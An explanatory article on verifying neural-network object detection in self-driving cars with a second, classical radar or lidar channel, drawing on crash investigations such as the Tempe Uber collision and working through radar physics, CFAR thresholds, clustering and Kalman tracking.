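# Checking neural-network perception with classical detectors in self-driving cars

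## Why self-driving cars check learned perception with a second method

A self-driving car's perception software turns sensor readings into a list of the objects around the car, with their positions and usually their speeds. The planning software uses this list to decide how to steer and brake. Neural networks now do most of the perception, and a network can miss a real obstacle without any sign of an error. One safeguard is to run a second detector that uses a different sensor or hand-written rules, and compare its output with the network's.

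Most of the data comes from cameras, radar and lidar. Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception*, class the camera as a passive sensor because it measures energy already in the scene. It captures colour and fine detail but works less well in darkness or glare. Radar and lidar are active sensors: radar emits radio waves, lidar emits laser light, and both measure distance by how long a reflection takes to return. Radar also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, but shows its shape only coarsely. Lidar produces a cloud of points that traces nearby surfaces in fairly fine detail, but it works less well in fog.

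Software then has to find objects in these readings. In learned perception, a neural network does this after training on labelled images or lidar scans, in which people have marked the cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A classical detector follows rules that engineers derive from geometry, physics or signal processing. A typical lidar version separates points on the ground from points above it, then groups neighbouring above-ground points into obstacles. It detects these obstacles without classifying them as cars or people. A channel is a complete path from sensor to object list that can report an obstacle by itself.

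Either kind of detector can miss a real obstacle or report one that does not exist, which is called a ghost. A car that brakes hard for a ghost endangers the traffic behind it. Engineers can usually reduce ghosts by requiring more evidence before the detector reports an obstacle, but the detector then misses more real ones.

### Why a miss is hard to catch from inside the network

A ghost detection can be examined because it has a position and a confidence score, which expresses how certain the network is, but a missed object may leave nothing to examine. Networks also produce wrong answers with high confidence, so high scores on the detected objects are poor evidence that the network missed nothing.

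In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested whether a network's confidence in its detections could identify frames where it missed something, without access to the correct answers. They ran CenterPoint, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data, on 6,019 test frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. In 918 frames, the network missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. They scored each monitor by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen frame with a miss as more suspect than a randomly chosen frame without one, so guessing gives 0.5. Confidence scored 0.436, worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame usually contains some object that the network detects with great certainty.

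Their best monitor used statistics of the network's internal activity over four successive frames, rather than confidence, and reached 0.704. This is a real but weak signal for driving. To catch 95 per cent of the bad frames, the monitor would also raise an alarm on 76 per cent of the good ones. The confidence test was crude, since it used only the highest score in each frame, and the researchers counted a detection more than three metres out of place as a miss. A finer use of the scores might do better, but it would have no data on a missed object that never received a score.

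Attempts to prove in advance that a neural network will not miss anything important offer little assurance, according to *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which proposes backing up learned perception with a classical lidar detector. Verifying even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Verification has succeeded only for small sets of inputs, and a car on the street encounters an enormous variety.

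### Four fatal crashes

Bansal and colleagues also surveyed fatal crashes that involved automated control and tabulated the four that had a public investigation report. All four reports come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) covers the earliest of these crashes, in which a Tesla drove into a semitrailer crossing its path near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. The car's automation "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck", according to the findings reproduced in ISHN's *Driver errors, overreliance on automation led to fatal Tesla crash*. Tesla said the system failed to perceive a white trailer against a bright sky, as Cars.com reported in *Tesla Autopilot Crash Probe Report Released*. This explains the camera's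 failure, but the car also had radar, which a bright sky does not affect.

In Mountain View, California, in March 2018, a Tesla hit a crash attenuator, the energy-absorbing barrier that shields the end of a road divider. The car did not detect the barrier, so it sped up towards the cruising speed the driver had set. This was the central finding of the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), as quoted in Computing's *Tesla in fatal 2018 crash didn't even brake, finds official report*. Another Tesla, in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, went under a crossing semitrailer at 69 mph without braking. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. According to the survey, the perception system ignored her because its classification of her kept changing.

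Bansal and colleagues conclude that misses recur in fatal crashes. The evidence supports that conclusion but little more. Four cases cannot establish a rate, and Bansal and colleagues say only that the sixteen other references, which they left out because they lacked public reports, "seem to follow this pattern". Three of the four cars had driver assistance, with a human who was supposed to watch the road, and the manufacturer had not designed some of the functions for crossing traffic. Bansal and colleagues describe how each system responded but do not claim that the response caused the crash. For Delray Beach, the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention.

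### What the sensors had registered in Tempe

Only the Uber vehicle was built to drive itself, and the NTSB used its recorded data to reconstruct the crash almost moment by moment. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 mph at night when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, classified her as a vehicle and estimated her speed. Lidar detected her at 5.2 seconds as an object of unknown type. The lidar label then switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" before becoming "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. She becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about 2 seconds before impact, although the investigators found the street considerably brighter than the recording suggests. At 1.5 seconds the label went back to "other", with the object now partly in the car's lane, and the software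 planned to steer around it. At 1.2 seconds the label returned to "bicycle", with the object directly ahead, and the planned maneuver could no longer avoid it.

The system then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false detections would cause violent manoeuvres. It then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, but the car hit her at 39 mph.

The software kept her on its object list from the first radar detection until the collision, so by a strict definition it did not miss her, and the survey's phrase about ignoring her existence is a little loose. But it discarded her movement history. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that each time an object's label changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path, and that it treated anything labelled "other" as standing still. A woman walking steadily across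 the road therefore became a series of new objects, many of them apparently motionless. The system never labelled her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber later replayed the recorded sensor readings through revised software that kept an object's history when its label changed. The company told the NTSB that this version classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, and the new software contained other changes, so the result does not isolate the effect of any one repair, but it indicates that the failure was in the processing of the sensor data, not in the sensors themselves.

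The car also had a second system, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which used a radar and a camera. The vehicle disabled it whenever Uber's software took control. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for ranking competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its system switched on. Braking began only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 of the simulations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph.

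Those figures somewhat overstate what the Volvo system could have done, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the pedestrian function's maximum operating speed. Still, the NTSB found that switching the system off without fully replacing it had "removed a layer of safety redundancy". After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

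### A different sensor or a different algorithm

Uber's replay kept the sensor data and changed the software, while the system in Volvo's simulation had its own sensors and software. A new sensor and a new algorithm guard against different errors, and an engineer can use either without the other, though people often call both "redundancy".

| | Same kind of algorithm | Different kind of algorithm |
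|---|---|---|
| **Same sensor** | Two separately trained networks on one camera | A network and a geometric clustering method on one lidar |
| **Different sensor** | A camera network and a lidar network | A camera network and classical radar processing |

A different sensor helps when a physical problem spoils the first sensor's readings. Headlight glare, for example, can wash out a camera image without affecting a lidar scan of the same road. When the readings are sound but the network misinterprets them, for example because an object looks unlike anything in its training examples, a different algorithm helps. Two networks on one camera offer the least protection because they share the lens, the light and quite possibly the training images. Bansal and colleagues make the more general point that running the same program on several computers protects against hardware failure but not against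 a fault in the program.

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built an example of the lower left cell. One network detects objects in camera images and another in lidar data, and a monitor checks that their object lists agree about the area the car is about to enter. The team tested it on a model car in a laboratory and judged the results qualitatively, so the work shows that the arrangement runs but doesn't measure how much safety it adds. Although the networks use different sensors, both depend on training examples, so changing the sensor may not help with a rare object that is absent from both training sets.

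The classical lidar detector of Bansal and colleagues belongs in the upper right cell whenever the network it checks also reads lidar. It uses a different method from the network, but anything that blinds the lidar blinds both detectors. Bansal and colleagues concede that better software cannot remove the sensor's own limits, and they leave combining several sensor types, all with verifiable algorithms, to future work. In the lower right cell, both the method and the sensor differ. That makes it the most attractive option in theory, but the two channels tend to have less in common to compare.

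### Fusion and cross-checking

Most cars with several sensors already fuse their data into one estimate, but this usually does not check for errors. A cross-check keeps two estimates separate and compares them to find errors in one of them.

Fusion describes an object better than either sensor does alone when their strengths differ. For example, a camera can outline an object sharply but leave its distance uncertain, while radar measures the distance but gives only a vague outline. Fusion also lets one sensor compensate when conditions defeat another, and it gives the planning software a single list of objects to work from. A cross-check doesn't improve any estimate, and when the channels disagree, it doesn't establish which of them is right.

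Fusion can hide disagreements between its inputs. Uber's system fused lidar, radar and camera data using a priority scheme that favoured some tracking methods over others and recent observations over older ones. Radar had produced a speed for the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Four tenths of a second later, the system held a new, unknown object with no velocity and predicted that it would stay still. As far as the published timeline shows, the system never flagged this conflict to the planning software. Comparing separate object lists might have flagged it.

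The Delray Beach crash shows another way to lose this information. Tesla told the NTSB that its emergency braking fused radar and camera data and needed both to agree before it acted. The vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck, and its output never matched the radar's, so the emergency braking did not activate. Requiring agreement is a sensible defence against false detections, because an error in one sensor cannot stop the car, but it also means the system does nothing when the sensors disagree. A cross-check would use that disagreement to trigger a warning. It is uncertain whether a warning would have come in time here. Tesla also said that the system was not designed for crossing traffic or for preventing crashes at high speed, and the NTSB brief does not establish that the radar had a usable detection of the truck.

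Bansal and colleagues go further and argue that fusion, as cars now use it, mixes safety with performance so thoroughly that odd interactions between features have led to collisions. They cite the four crashes, which are limited evidence for such a broad claim, and they are arguing for their own alternative. A car can also combine the two approaches by driving on a fused estimate and using a separate channel only to check it.

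A second channel helps to the extent that it can detect the first channel's errors and does not make the same ones. Lidar cannot detect an error about the colour of a traffic light, because it does not measure colour. In thick fog, a camera and a lidar may both miss the same stopped truck, and comparing their object lists then raises no alarm because the lists match.

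## What one sensor can confirm about another

A cross-check can find errors only in the properties that both channels can measure, called their shared features. Which properties are shared depends on the physics of the two sensors and on the place, the light and the weather.

Each channel's output fits some possible scenes and rules out the rest. Two channels contradict each other exactly when no scene fits both outputs, allowing for measurement error. Suppose a camera channel reports a pedestrian in a red coat about 40 metres ahead, and a radar channel reports a reflector at 40.2 metres. If the coat is really blue, or the "pedestrian" is really a post, the camera channel is wrong, but many scenes still fit both outputs, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

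One sensor can sometimes check another's output indirectly. Radar does not measure an object's class directly, but the label "pedestrian" implies a low speed, so a radar speed of 20 metres per second contradicts it. The driverless-car company Waymo (2021) describes a camera detecting an apparent stop sign and lidar helping to show that it is a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus. Lidar cannot read the sign, but it measures a flat surface where a signpost should be.

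| Feature | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes, given light and contrast | Yes, but weak reflectors and fixed objects are difficult | Yes, within a range that fog shortens |
| Distance | Inferred from the image | Measured | Measured |
| Direction | Fine | Coarse | Fine |
| Speed along the line of sight | Inferred from successive images | Measured | Inferred from successive scans |
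| Sideways speed | Inferred from successive images | Rough estimate from successive positions | Inferred from successive scans |
| Height | Inferred, if the distance is known | Poor or absent | Measured |
| Size | Inferred, if the distance is known | Poor | Measured for the visible side |
| Class | Yes | Limited | Partly, from shape |
| Colour | Yes | No | No |
| Text | Yes | No | No |

An inferred value allows a less strict check than a measured one. A single camera usually infers distance from how far below the horizon an object meets the road. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, the feet of a person 40 metres away are 2.1 degrees below the horizon. If the camera tilts by half a degree and the software does not correct for it, the person appears to be 32 or 52 metres away, depending on the direction of the tilt. A radar distance of 40 metres would then differ from the camera's by 8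 or 12 metres, even though both sensors had detected the same person.

Cheng and Cao (2025), in *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking*, compared the two sensors in controlled trials with a person and a car. On average, the camera placed the person about 1.8 metres from the true position, and the radar about 0.4 metres. But the radar tracker missed about 22 per cent of true positions, compared with about 4 per cent for the camera, and nearly all of the radar tracker's misses were of the person. The radar detector was itself a neural network, so these figures do not describe radar in general. They suggest that radar is a good check on a pedestrian's distance, but that when radar detects nothing, this is poor evidence that no pedestrian is there.

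### Range, speed and angle

An automotive radar transmits chirps, radio tones whose frequency rises steadily, and mixes each echo with the tone it is transmitting when the echo returns. The echo has a lower frequency because it was transmitted earlier, and mixing produces a signal at the difference between the two frequencies, which grows with distance. For an object at range R, the difference is 2SR/c, where S is the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises and c is the speed of light, as Fang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain in *RaMOD*, a paper on detecting moving road users with radar.

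Two objects at slightly different ranges produce two slightly different tones. In a chirp that lasts T seconds, the radar can separate tones that differ by at least 1/T. The ranges must therefore differ by at least c/(2ST). Since S times T is the span of frequencies that the chirp covers, its bandwidth B, this simplifies to:

range resolution = c / 2B

A radar with a bandwidth of 1 GHz has a range resolution of 3 × 10⁸ / (2 × 10⁹) = 0.15 metres. Resolution is the smallest gap at which two objects appear separate, and the error in measuring one object's distance can be much smaller. Quintanilla, Block and Nafisi (2025), in *Understanding Range and Angular Resolution in mmWave Radar Devices*, give a resolution of about 3 centimetres and an accuracy of about 1 millimetre for the radar chips of their employer, Texas Instruments. Both figures are far finer than a cross-check on the road needs.

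Radar measures speed using the Doppler effect. When an object approaches at speed v, the path to it and back shortens by 2v every second, and each wavelength of shortening adds one cycle to the echo. The frequency shift is therefore 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radar, the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres, so an object approaching at 10 metres per second shifts the echo's frequency by about 5,100 cycles per second. The radar in Fang and colleagues' experiments measures speed in steps of 0.18 metres per second.

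The radar could also measure speeds correctly only up to about 23 metres per second. It samples the Doppler shift once per cycle of chirps, so it misreads faster speeds, much as a wheel on film can seem to turn backwards. An oncoming vehicle closing at 25.8 metres per second appeared to be receding at 20.6. A cross-check that used the raw radar speed would find that the radar and camera disagreed even though neither had failed.

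Angle is the weak measurement. A radar finds direction by comparing the echo's arrival across a row of antennas. Echoes from two directions an angle θ apart differ in path by about Dθ across a row of width D, the aperture, and the radar can separate them once that difference reaches roughly one wavelength:

angular resolution ≈ λ / D

A radar with a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres and an aperture of 10 centimetres has an angular resolution of 0.039 radians, or 2.2 degrees, straight ahead. At 50 metres, two objects side by side must be about 2 metres apart for the radar to separate them by angle. That is more than the width of most cars and over half the width of a typical lane. According to the formula in *Diffusion-Based mmWave Radar Point Cloud Enhancement Driven by Range Images* (2025), the smallest separable angle is inversely proportional to the cosine of the angle from straight ahead,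 so at 60 degrees to the side the minimum separation doubles.

Radars are usually worse at separating objects by height than by horizontal direction. *3D Object Reconstruction with mmWave Radars* (2025) explains that most commercial radars have many antennas along one dimension and far fewer along the other. If the vertical aperture were a quarter of the 10 centimetres given above, the radar could separate two objects at 50 metres only if one was nearly 8 metres above the other, so a stopped truck and the bridge over it would appear as one object.

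Radar can place a lone object more easily, because its accuracy in angle is also better than its resolution. Quintanilla and colleagues give an error of about 1 degree straight ahead, or 0.9 metres at a distance of 50 metres, and up to 5 degrees at the edge of the view. Radar can therefore often confirm the lane of a single car on an open road. Traffic makes this harder. In *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, a review of the known limits of car radar, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) report that two vehicles travelling side by side at nearly the same speed may appear as one, and that a car in the next lane may seem to be straight ahead.

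Radar also gives little information about size. Pandharipande and colleagues note that a vehicle in the nuScenes recordings typically produces fewer than ten radar points. The strength of the echo does not reliably indicate size either, because it also depends on shape, material and viewing angle. Guardrail posts and the access ladders on trucks reflect strongly, while pedestrians and bicycles reflect weakly.

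### Stopped cars and people crossing

Doppler separates moving objects from their surroundings well when the radar is stationary. On a moving car, the surroundings also move relative to the radar. If the car drives at speed v, a fixed object at angle θ from straight ahead approaches at v cos θ. At 20 metres per second, a parked car straight ahead and the bridge behind it both approach at 20, while a wall 60 degrees to the side approaches at 10. Fixed objects can therefore approach at any speed from 0 to 20 metres per second, depending on their angle, and a stopped car's speed doesn't distinguish it from the road, signs and barriers.

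Some moving road users fall into the same band. A cyclist riding ahead of the car at 5 metres per second approaches it at 15. RaMOD removes every echo in the band before it searches for objects, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this also removes a small portion of moving objects, mainly slower ones ahead travelling in the same direction. This filtering suits a detector of moving traffic, but it would be a serious flaw in a checker meant to find what a camera missed.

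Radar detects stationary objects, but Scholtes and Eckstein explain that car systems often ignore those detections, especially for objects that have not been seen moving, because an overhead sign or bridge could otherwise trigger the brakes. They cite recordings by comma.ai, a maker of driver-assistance software. Overhead structures triggered two of ten automatic emergency brakings in which the driver did not intervene, and a plastic container and a metal plate on the road each caused an unnecessary braking. An empty drink can may also be enough to trigger the brakes.

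Ford's adaptive cruise control uses both camera and radar, but ignores reported stationary objects when the car approaches them at 62 mph or more, because of possible false detections at long distances, according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). The document comes from the US road-safety regulator's investigation of BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system. In two crashes in early 2024, Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night, at 74.7 and 72.4 mph, without braking first, and three people died.

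The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026). It also judged that the circumstances were likely beyond the capabilities of the cars' collision-avoidance systems, and in one case it listed the automation's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car as a contributing factor. The findings do not establish what the radar had registered. Still, a car that ignores stationary objects above a set speed cannot use radar to confirm a stopped vehicle on a motorway, even if the echo is clear.

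A pedestrian crossing at right angles presents a similar problem, because Doppler measures only motion along the line of sight and hers is almost entirely sideways. If she is 40 metres ahead and 2 metres to one side, and walks across the road at 1.4 metres per second, her speed towards the radar is 1.4 × 2/40, or 0.07 metres per second. That is less than half of one speed step in the radar described above, so the radar measures the same speed for her as for the road surface beneath her.

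Her arms and legs add small Doppler shifts of their own, known as a micro-Doppler signature. This signature can help to identify a pedestrian but is insufficient for locating one, according to *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2023). It is also faint in this case, because the limbs of someone crossing swing mostly sideways too. Radar can still detect her, because she reflects radio waves from a particular distance and direction. Uber's radar detected the woman in Tempe as she crossed.

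Radar may also indicate an obstacle that is not there. Its waves can bounce off a guardrail or a concrete wall, travel back and forth between two vehicles, or reflect from the underside of a truck, and each of these paths can create a false detection, called a ghost. Kopp, Kellner and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data*, note that ghosts may recur at similar positions in several measurements in a row. Waiting for a second detection therefore does not reliably remove them. A radar detection beside a guardrail is also weaker evidence than one on an open road that the camera missed something.

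Neural networks can extract much more from radar than distance and speed. In *RadarOSV*, Fang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) combined two radars to estimate the shape, class and speed of objects without a camera or lidar. The system's accuracy averaged 75.5 per cent across four classes of road user, measured within regions where an object was known to be. Its sideways speeds are learned estimates, because Doppler does not measure them. The system was also trained on lidar-derived shapes and human labels, so if a car used it to check a camera network, both the check and the camera network would depend on training examples.

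### Where both sensors can see

Two sensors can detect the same feature only in the part of the scene that both cover. If one sensor reports an object and the other does not, the missing detection contradicts the report only where the second sensor should have detected the object.

A sensor's coverage depends on its range as well as its direction. Waymo describes a truck on a motorway that detects slowing traffic at long distance with camera and radar, and gets detailed lidar data only as it comes closer. Until then, lidar cannot confirm what the camera and radar detect. Bends and hills also change how much the sensors' views overlap. A vehicle can drop out of a radar's narrow vertical view at the crest of a hill, or when hard braking tips the self-driving car's nose down.

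Weather shrinks the overlap unevenly. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that lidar range falls in proportion to how strongly the air weakens the beam. With typical values, haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A lidar with a range of 75 metres in clear air would reach 7.5 metres in haze and less than a metre in dense fog. These figures are rough, but they show how quickly a lidar can stop being useful for checking another sensor.

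Bad weather affects radar far less. Scholtes and Eckstein found that fog and dust have little or no effect on it. Heavy rain does weaken the echo and shorten the range, and a film of water on the sensor can bend the beam.

### A pedestrian at 40 metres

Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, towards the woman in the example above. The car has one camera and the radar with a 1 GHz bandwidth and a 10-centimetre aperture. At 40 metres, this radar can separate two objects if they are 15 centimetres apart in distance, but they must be about 1.6 metres apart if they are side by side.

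| Conditions | Likely camera output | What radar can confirm | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | A pedestrian, with a precise direction and a rough distance | Something is there; its distance; its approximate direction; its approach speed | That it is a person, which way she is walking, and her exact position in the lane |
| Night | The same, or nothing | The same, if the camera detects her | The same; if the camera misses her, also whether the radar has detected a real obstacle |
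| Fog that hides her from the camera | Nothing | Nothing, because there is no camera detection to confirm | Everything the radar reports, including whether the obstacle exists |

By day the camera is unlikely to miss a pedestrian, and radar's most useful addition is her distance. Radar also measures her approach speed, but this is less useful. If it matches the car's own speed, she is not moving along the road, but the match can't show whether she is about to walk in front of the car.

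At night the radar's measurements are the same, but they are more useful because the camera is more likely to miss a pedestrian. The cross-check is meant to catch cases where the radar detects something and the camera does not. But such a detection could also come from a drain cover or a signpost, and a system that discards stationary objects would probably discard the pedestrian too. According to Waymo, tests by the American Automobile Association found that systems with only cameras and radar frequently failed to protect pedestrians in the dark. Waymo has a commercial interest in this finding because its own cars carry lidar.

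In fog, radar may be the only sensor that detects a pedestrian. That is a good reason to fit radar, but it no longer provides a cross-check. With no second sensor to confirm the detection, the car cannot tell a person from a ghost (a false radar return).

### What a car must know to avoid a collision

In none of the three cases can radar alone confirm that the obstacle is a person. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car can avoid hitting her without that information. They treat driving as the task of reaching a destination without entering the area of any obstacle. If O₁, O₂ and so on are the areas that the obstacles occupy, the car must stay outside each of them at every step. But to be outside every area separately is the same as to be outside all of them combined:

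outside O₁ and outside O₂ and … = outside (O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ …)

The planner therefore needs only the combined area the obstacles occupy, not their types or the boundaries between them.

They then remove other features in the same way. Height matters only for whether the car can pass underneath the object. The car doesn't need to detect an obstacle completely hidden behind another, since avoiding the nearer one avoids both. This leaves the distance to the obstacle's nearest point and a line on the road that the car must not cross. To find the line, they draw a circle around the sensor that just touches the obstacle, then draw a straight segment tangent to the circle at that point to represent the obstacle's width.

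Overestimating the distance to an obstacle is a more serious error than underestimating it. An underestimate makes the car brake early and drive less smoothly, but an overestimate may make every decision based on that distance unsafe. The detector therefore needs a firm upper limit on how much it can overestimate distance.

These requirements suit lidar, which measures distance, width and height directly. Radar measures distance very well but lateral position poorly, except at close range, where its 2.2-degree angle covers less road. It also struggles to tell whether an object is high enough to drive under, which is why bridges trigger false braking.

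The Tempe crash gives the argument some support. Uber's software discarded the woman's movement history whenever her label changed, and a detector that assigns no labels cannot fail that way. The argument is weaker for obstacles that are about to move, because the areas in the formula can change with time and the car must stay outside them at each future step, but a detector measures only where they are now.

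A car travelling at 50 km/h that starts braking after half a second and decelerates at 7 m/s² needs about 21 metres and 2.5 seconds to stop. In that time, a child who runs out from the kerb at 3 metres per second covers more than 7 metres. If the car doesn't know the class of each object, it must either allow for 7 metres of movement by every litter bin and letter box beside the road, which would make driving in towns almost impossible, or treat every object as fixed, including a child about to step out.

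Bansal and colleagues accept that knowing an object's class helps to predict its movement, but they count this as an improvement in the car's performance, although for the child it is a matter of safety. A detector that doesn't label objects can still respond once she has stepped out, and the car can stop if it is more than 21 metres away. Recognising her as a child earlier gives the car time to slow down before she moves.

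A detector without labels treats a plastic bag blowing across the road as an obstacle because the bag occupies space, so the car brakes. Braking avoids a harmless collision but risks a harmful one from behind. The car can avoid the bag without knowing what it is, but something has to establish that hitting it is safe. If the camera network correctly identifies the bag and ignores it, a lidar check will report that the camera missed an obstacle, and the two channels share no feature that could resolve the disagreement.

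At a red light there may be no obstacle. The stop line is painted on the road, and the danger is traffic that has not arrived yet. Bansal and colleagues leave road signs and similar information to the driving software rather than to collision avoidance, which is consistent with their definition. So if the network mistakes red for green, their checker finds no error until a crossing car comes into view, which may be too late to stop. To check the colour itself, the car needs a second camera channel or a traffic light that transmits its state by radio.

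## Building the classical detector

A classical detector runs a fixed series of calculations, and engineers choose a handful of settings for each one. If the detector misses an obstacle, they can replay the recording and find which calculation dropped it. Radar needs more calculations than lidar because its raw signal is a mixture of overlapping tones, while lidar delivers distances directly.

### From chirps to a range-Doppler map

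Once the radar has mixed the echoes with the outgoing chirp, the software has to separate the tones that objects at different ranges produce. It samples the mixed signal a few hundred times during each chirp and stores each chirp's samples as one column of a table. The software then applies a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, to each column. Each row of the resulting table holds the echoes from one narrow band of range.

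A second Fourier transform runs along each row, from chirp to chirp, to measure speed. A single chirp is too short for the Doppler shift to matter, as Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier explain in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026). The radar instead uses the change between chirps in the tone's phase, which is its position within a cycle. Suppose an object approaches at 10 metres per second and the chirps start 50 microseconds apart. The object moves half a millimetre between chirps, far too little to change its row. But the round trip shortens by a millimetre, about a quarter of the 3.9-millimetre wavelength, so the phase shifts by about 92 degrees between chirps. The second transform converts this steady shift into a speed.

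The result is a range-Doppler map, a grid in which each cell holds the strength of the echoes at one range and one speed. In *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array*, Kurtoğlu and Rahman (2025) simulated a 77 GHz radar that takes 256 samples in each of 256 chirps, which gives a map of 65,536 cells. Two speeds must differ by at least λ/(2KT) to appear separately, where K is the number of chirps and T the time between them (*Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving*, 2019), so a longer series of chirps separates speeds more finely. For the simulated radar, with chirps 10 microseconds apart, the minimum difference is 0.76 metres per second.

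Engert and colleagues add two refinements. They fade the samples in and out at the edges of the table, because an abrupt edge makes a strong echo spill into distant cells. They also average the maps from all the antennas, which evens out the noise.

### The detection threshold

Every cell contains some noise, so the software needs a threshold above which a cell counts as a detection. The noise level varies across the map and over time, so a fixed threshold would produce many false detections in some places and miss weak echoes in others. Most car radars therefore use a constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detector, which adjusts the threshold to the noise around each cell.

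The most common version averages the strength of nearby cells, known as training cells. It leaves out the guard cells, those right next to the tested cell, because an object's own echo can leak into them and raise the noise estimate, as *A Point Cloud Enhancement Method for 4D mmWave Radar Imagery* (2024) explains. It then multiplies the average by a factor a:

threshold = a × average of the training cells

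a = M (P_fa^(−1/M) − 1)

M is the number of training cells, and P_fa is the probability that noise alone pushes a cell over the threshold. The formula assumes that noise exceeds x times its true average with probability e^(−x). If engineers knew the true average, they could set a to ln(1/P_fa), which is 9.2 for a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000. But an average over M cells is sometimes too low, so a must be slightly larger. With 56 training cells, the number Kurtoğlu and Rahman used, a is 10.0.

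If the training cells average 2 units, the threshold is 20. A cell with 24 units counts as a detection and a cell with 15 does not. Across 65,536 cells of pure noise, this setting produces six or seven false detections per map. Lowering the false-alarm probability to one in a million raises a to 15.7 and the threshold to 31. Noise then causes about one false detection in every 15 maps, but the cell with 24 units, which might have been a pedestrian, is no longer detected.

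The false-alarm rate stays constant only if the noise behaves as the formula assumes, and Pandharipande and colleagues note that real noise and interference may not. The formula also sets no limit on misses, which depend on how strongly an object reflects and what is near it. Suppose a truck's echo, 1,000 times as strong as the noise, falls in one of the 56 training cells around a pedestrian. The average rises from 1 to almost 19 times the noise level, and the threshold rises to almost 190 times the noise level. If the pedestrian's echo is 50 times as strong as the noise, the detector misses it, although the same echo would easily exceed the threshold on an empty road.

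Engineers have several remedies for this masking. *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025) describes one that starts from a rough noise estimate, discards cells too strong to be noise, and estimates the noise again from the rest. In the example, it would discard the truck's cell, and the threshold would fall back to about 10.

### From detections to tracked objects

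The software next estimates a direction for each cell that passed the threshold, by comparing the echo's phase across the antennas. This is the weak measurement described earlier. Kurtoğlu and Rahman simulated two objects, at 10 and −15 degrees, with eight receiving antennas. A Fourier transform found the correct direction for one object but placed the other at 23 degrees, an error of more than 10 metres at a range of 50 metres. More refined methods separate directions better but need more computing.

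A large object usually produces several detections, which the software has to group. Radar systems often do this with DBSCAN, which uses a set radius and a minimum number of points. A detection with at least the minimum number of points within the radius starts a cluster. The cluster takes in those neighbours, then the neighbours of any of them that also meet the minimum, and so on until there are no more to add. DBSCAN discards points that belong to no cluster. According to *Analysis of Processing Pipelines for Indoor Human Tracking using FMCW radar* (2024), DBSCAN suits radar because it handles irregular shapes and identifies stray points automatically.

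Discarding stray points is risky for a checker. If a group needs at least three points and a pedestrian produces only two, the software discards them as noise. A minimum of one keeps them but also keeps every false detection. The software can compare speeds as well as positions. The roadside radars in *Cooperative RADAR Sensors for the Digital Test Field A9 (KoRA9)* (2022) group detections by range and Doppler speed, which helps to separate a moving person from a parked car nearby.

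The last step is tracking, which links detections of the same object over time. A Kalman filter, the usual method, stores an estimated position and speed for each object, with a variance that expresses how uncertain they are. Before each new measurement, it predicts where the object should be. It then corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = P / (P + R)

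P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement. Suppose a car was 40 metres away and closing at 10 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, the filter predicts 39.0 metres, with a typical error of 0.4 metres, and the radar measures 39.5 metres, with a typical error of 0.2 metres. The variances are 0.16 and 0.04, so K is 0.8 and the new estimate is 39.4 metres. The estimate is closer to the measurement because the measurement is more precise.

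Tracking also removes false detections. With the lower threshold, noise produces six or seven detections per map. If the tracker accepts an object only after a second detection in the next map, within a block of 25 cells around the predicted cell, each false detection has about a 1 in 400 chance of being confirmed. That leaves roughly one false object in 60 maps, and the weak echo of 24 units still passes the threshold. Waiting for the second detection delays acceptance by one map, or possibly longer if the radar detects the object only intermittently. The test works less well against reflection ghosts, which tend to recur.

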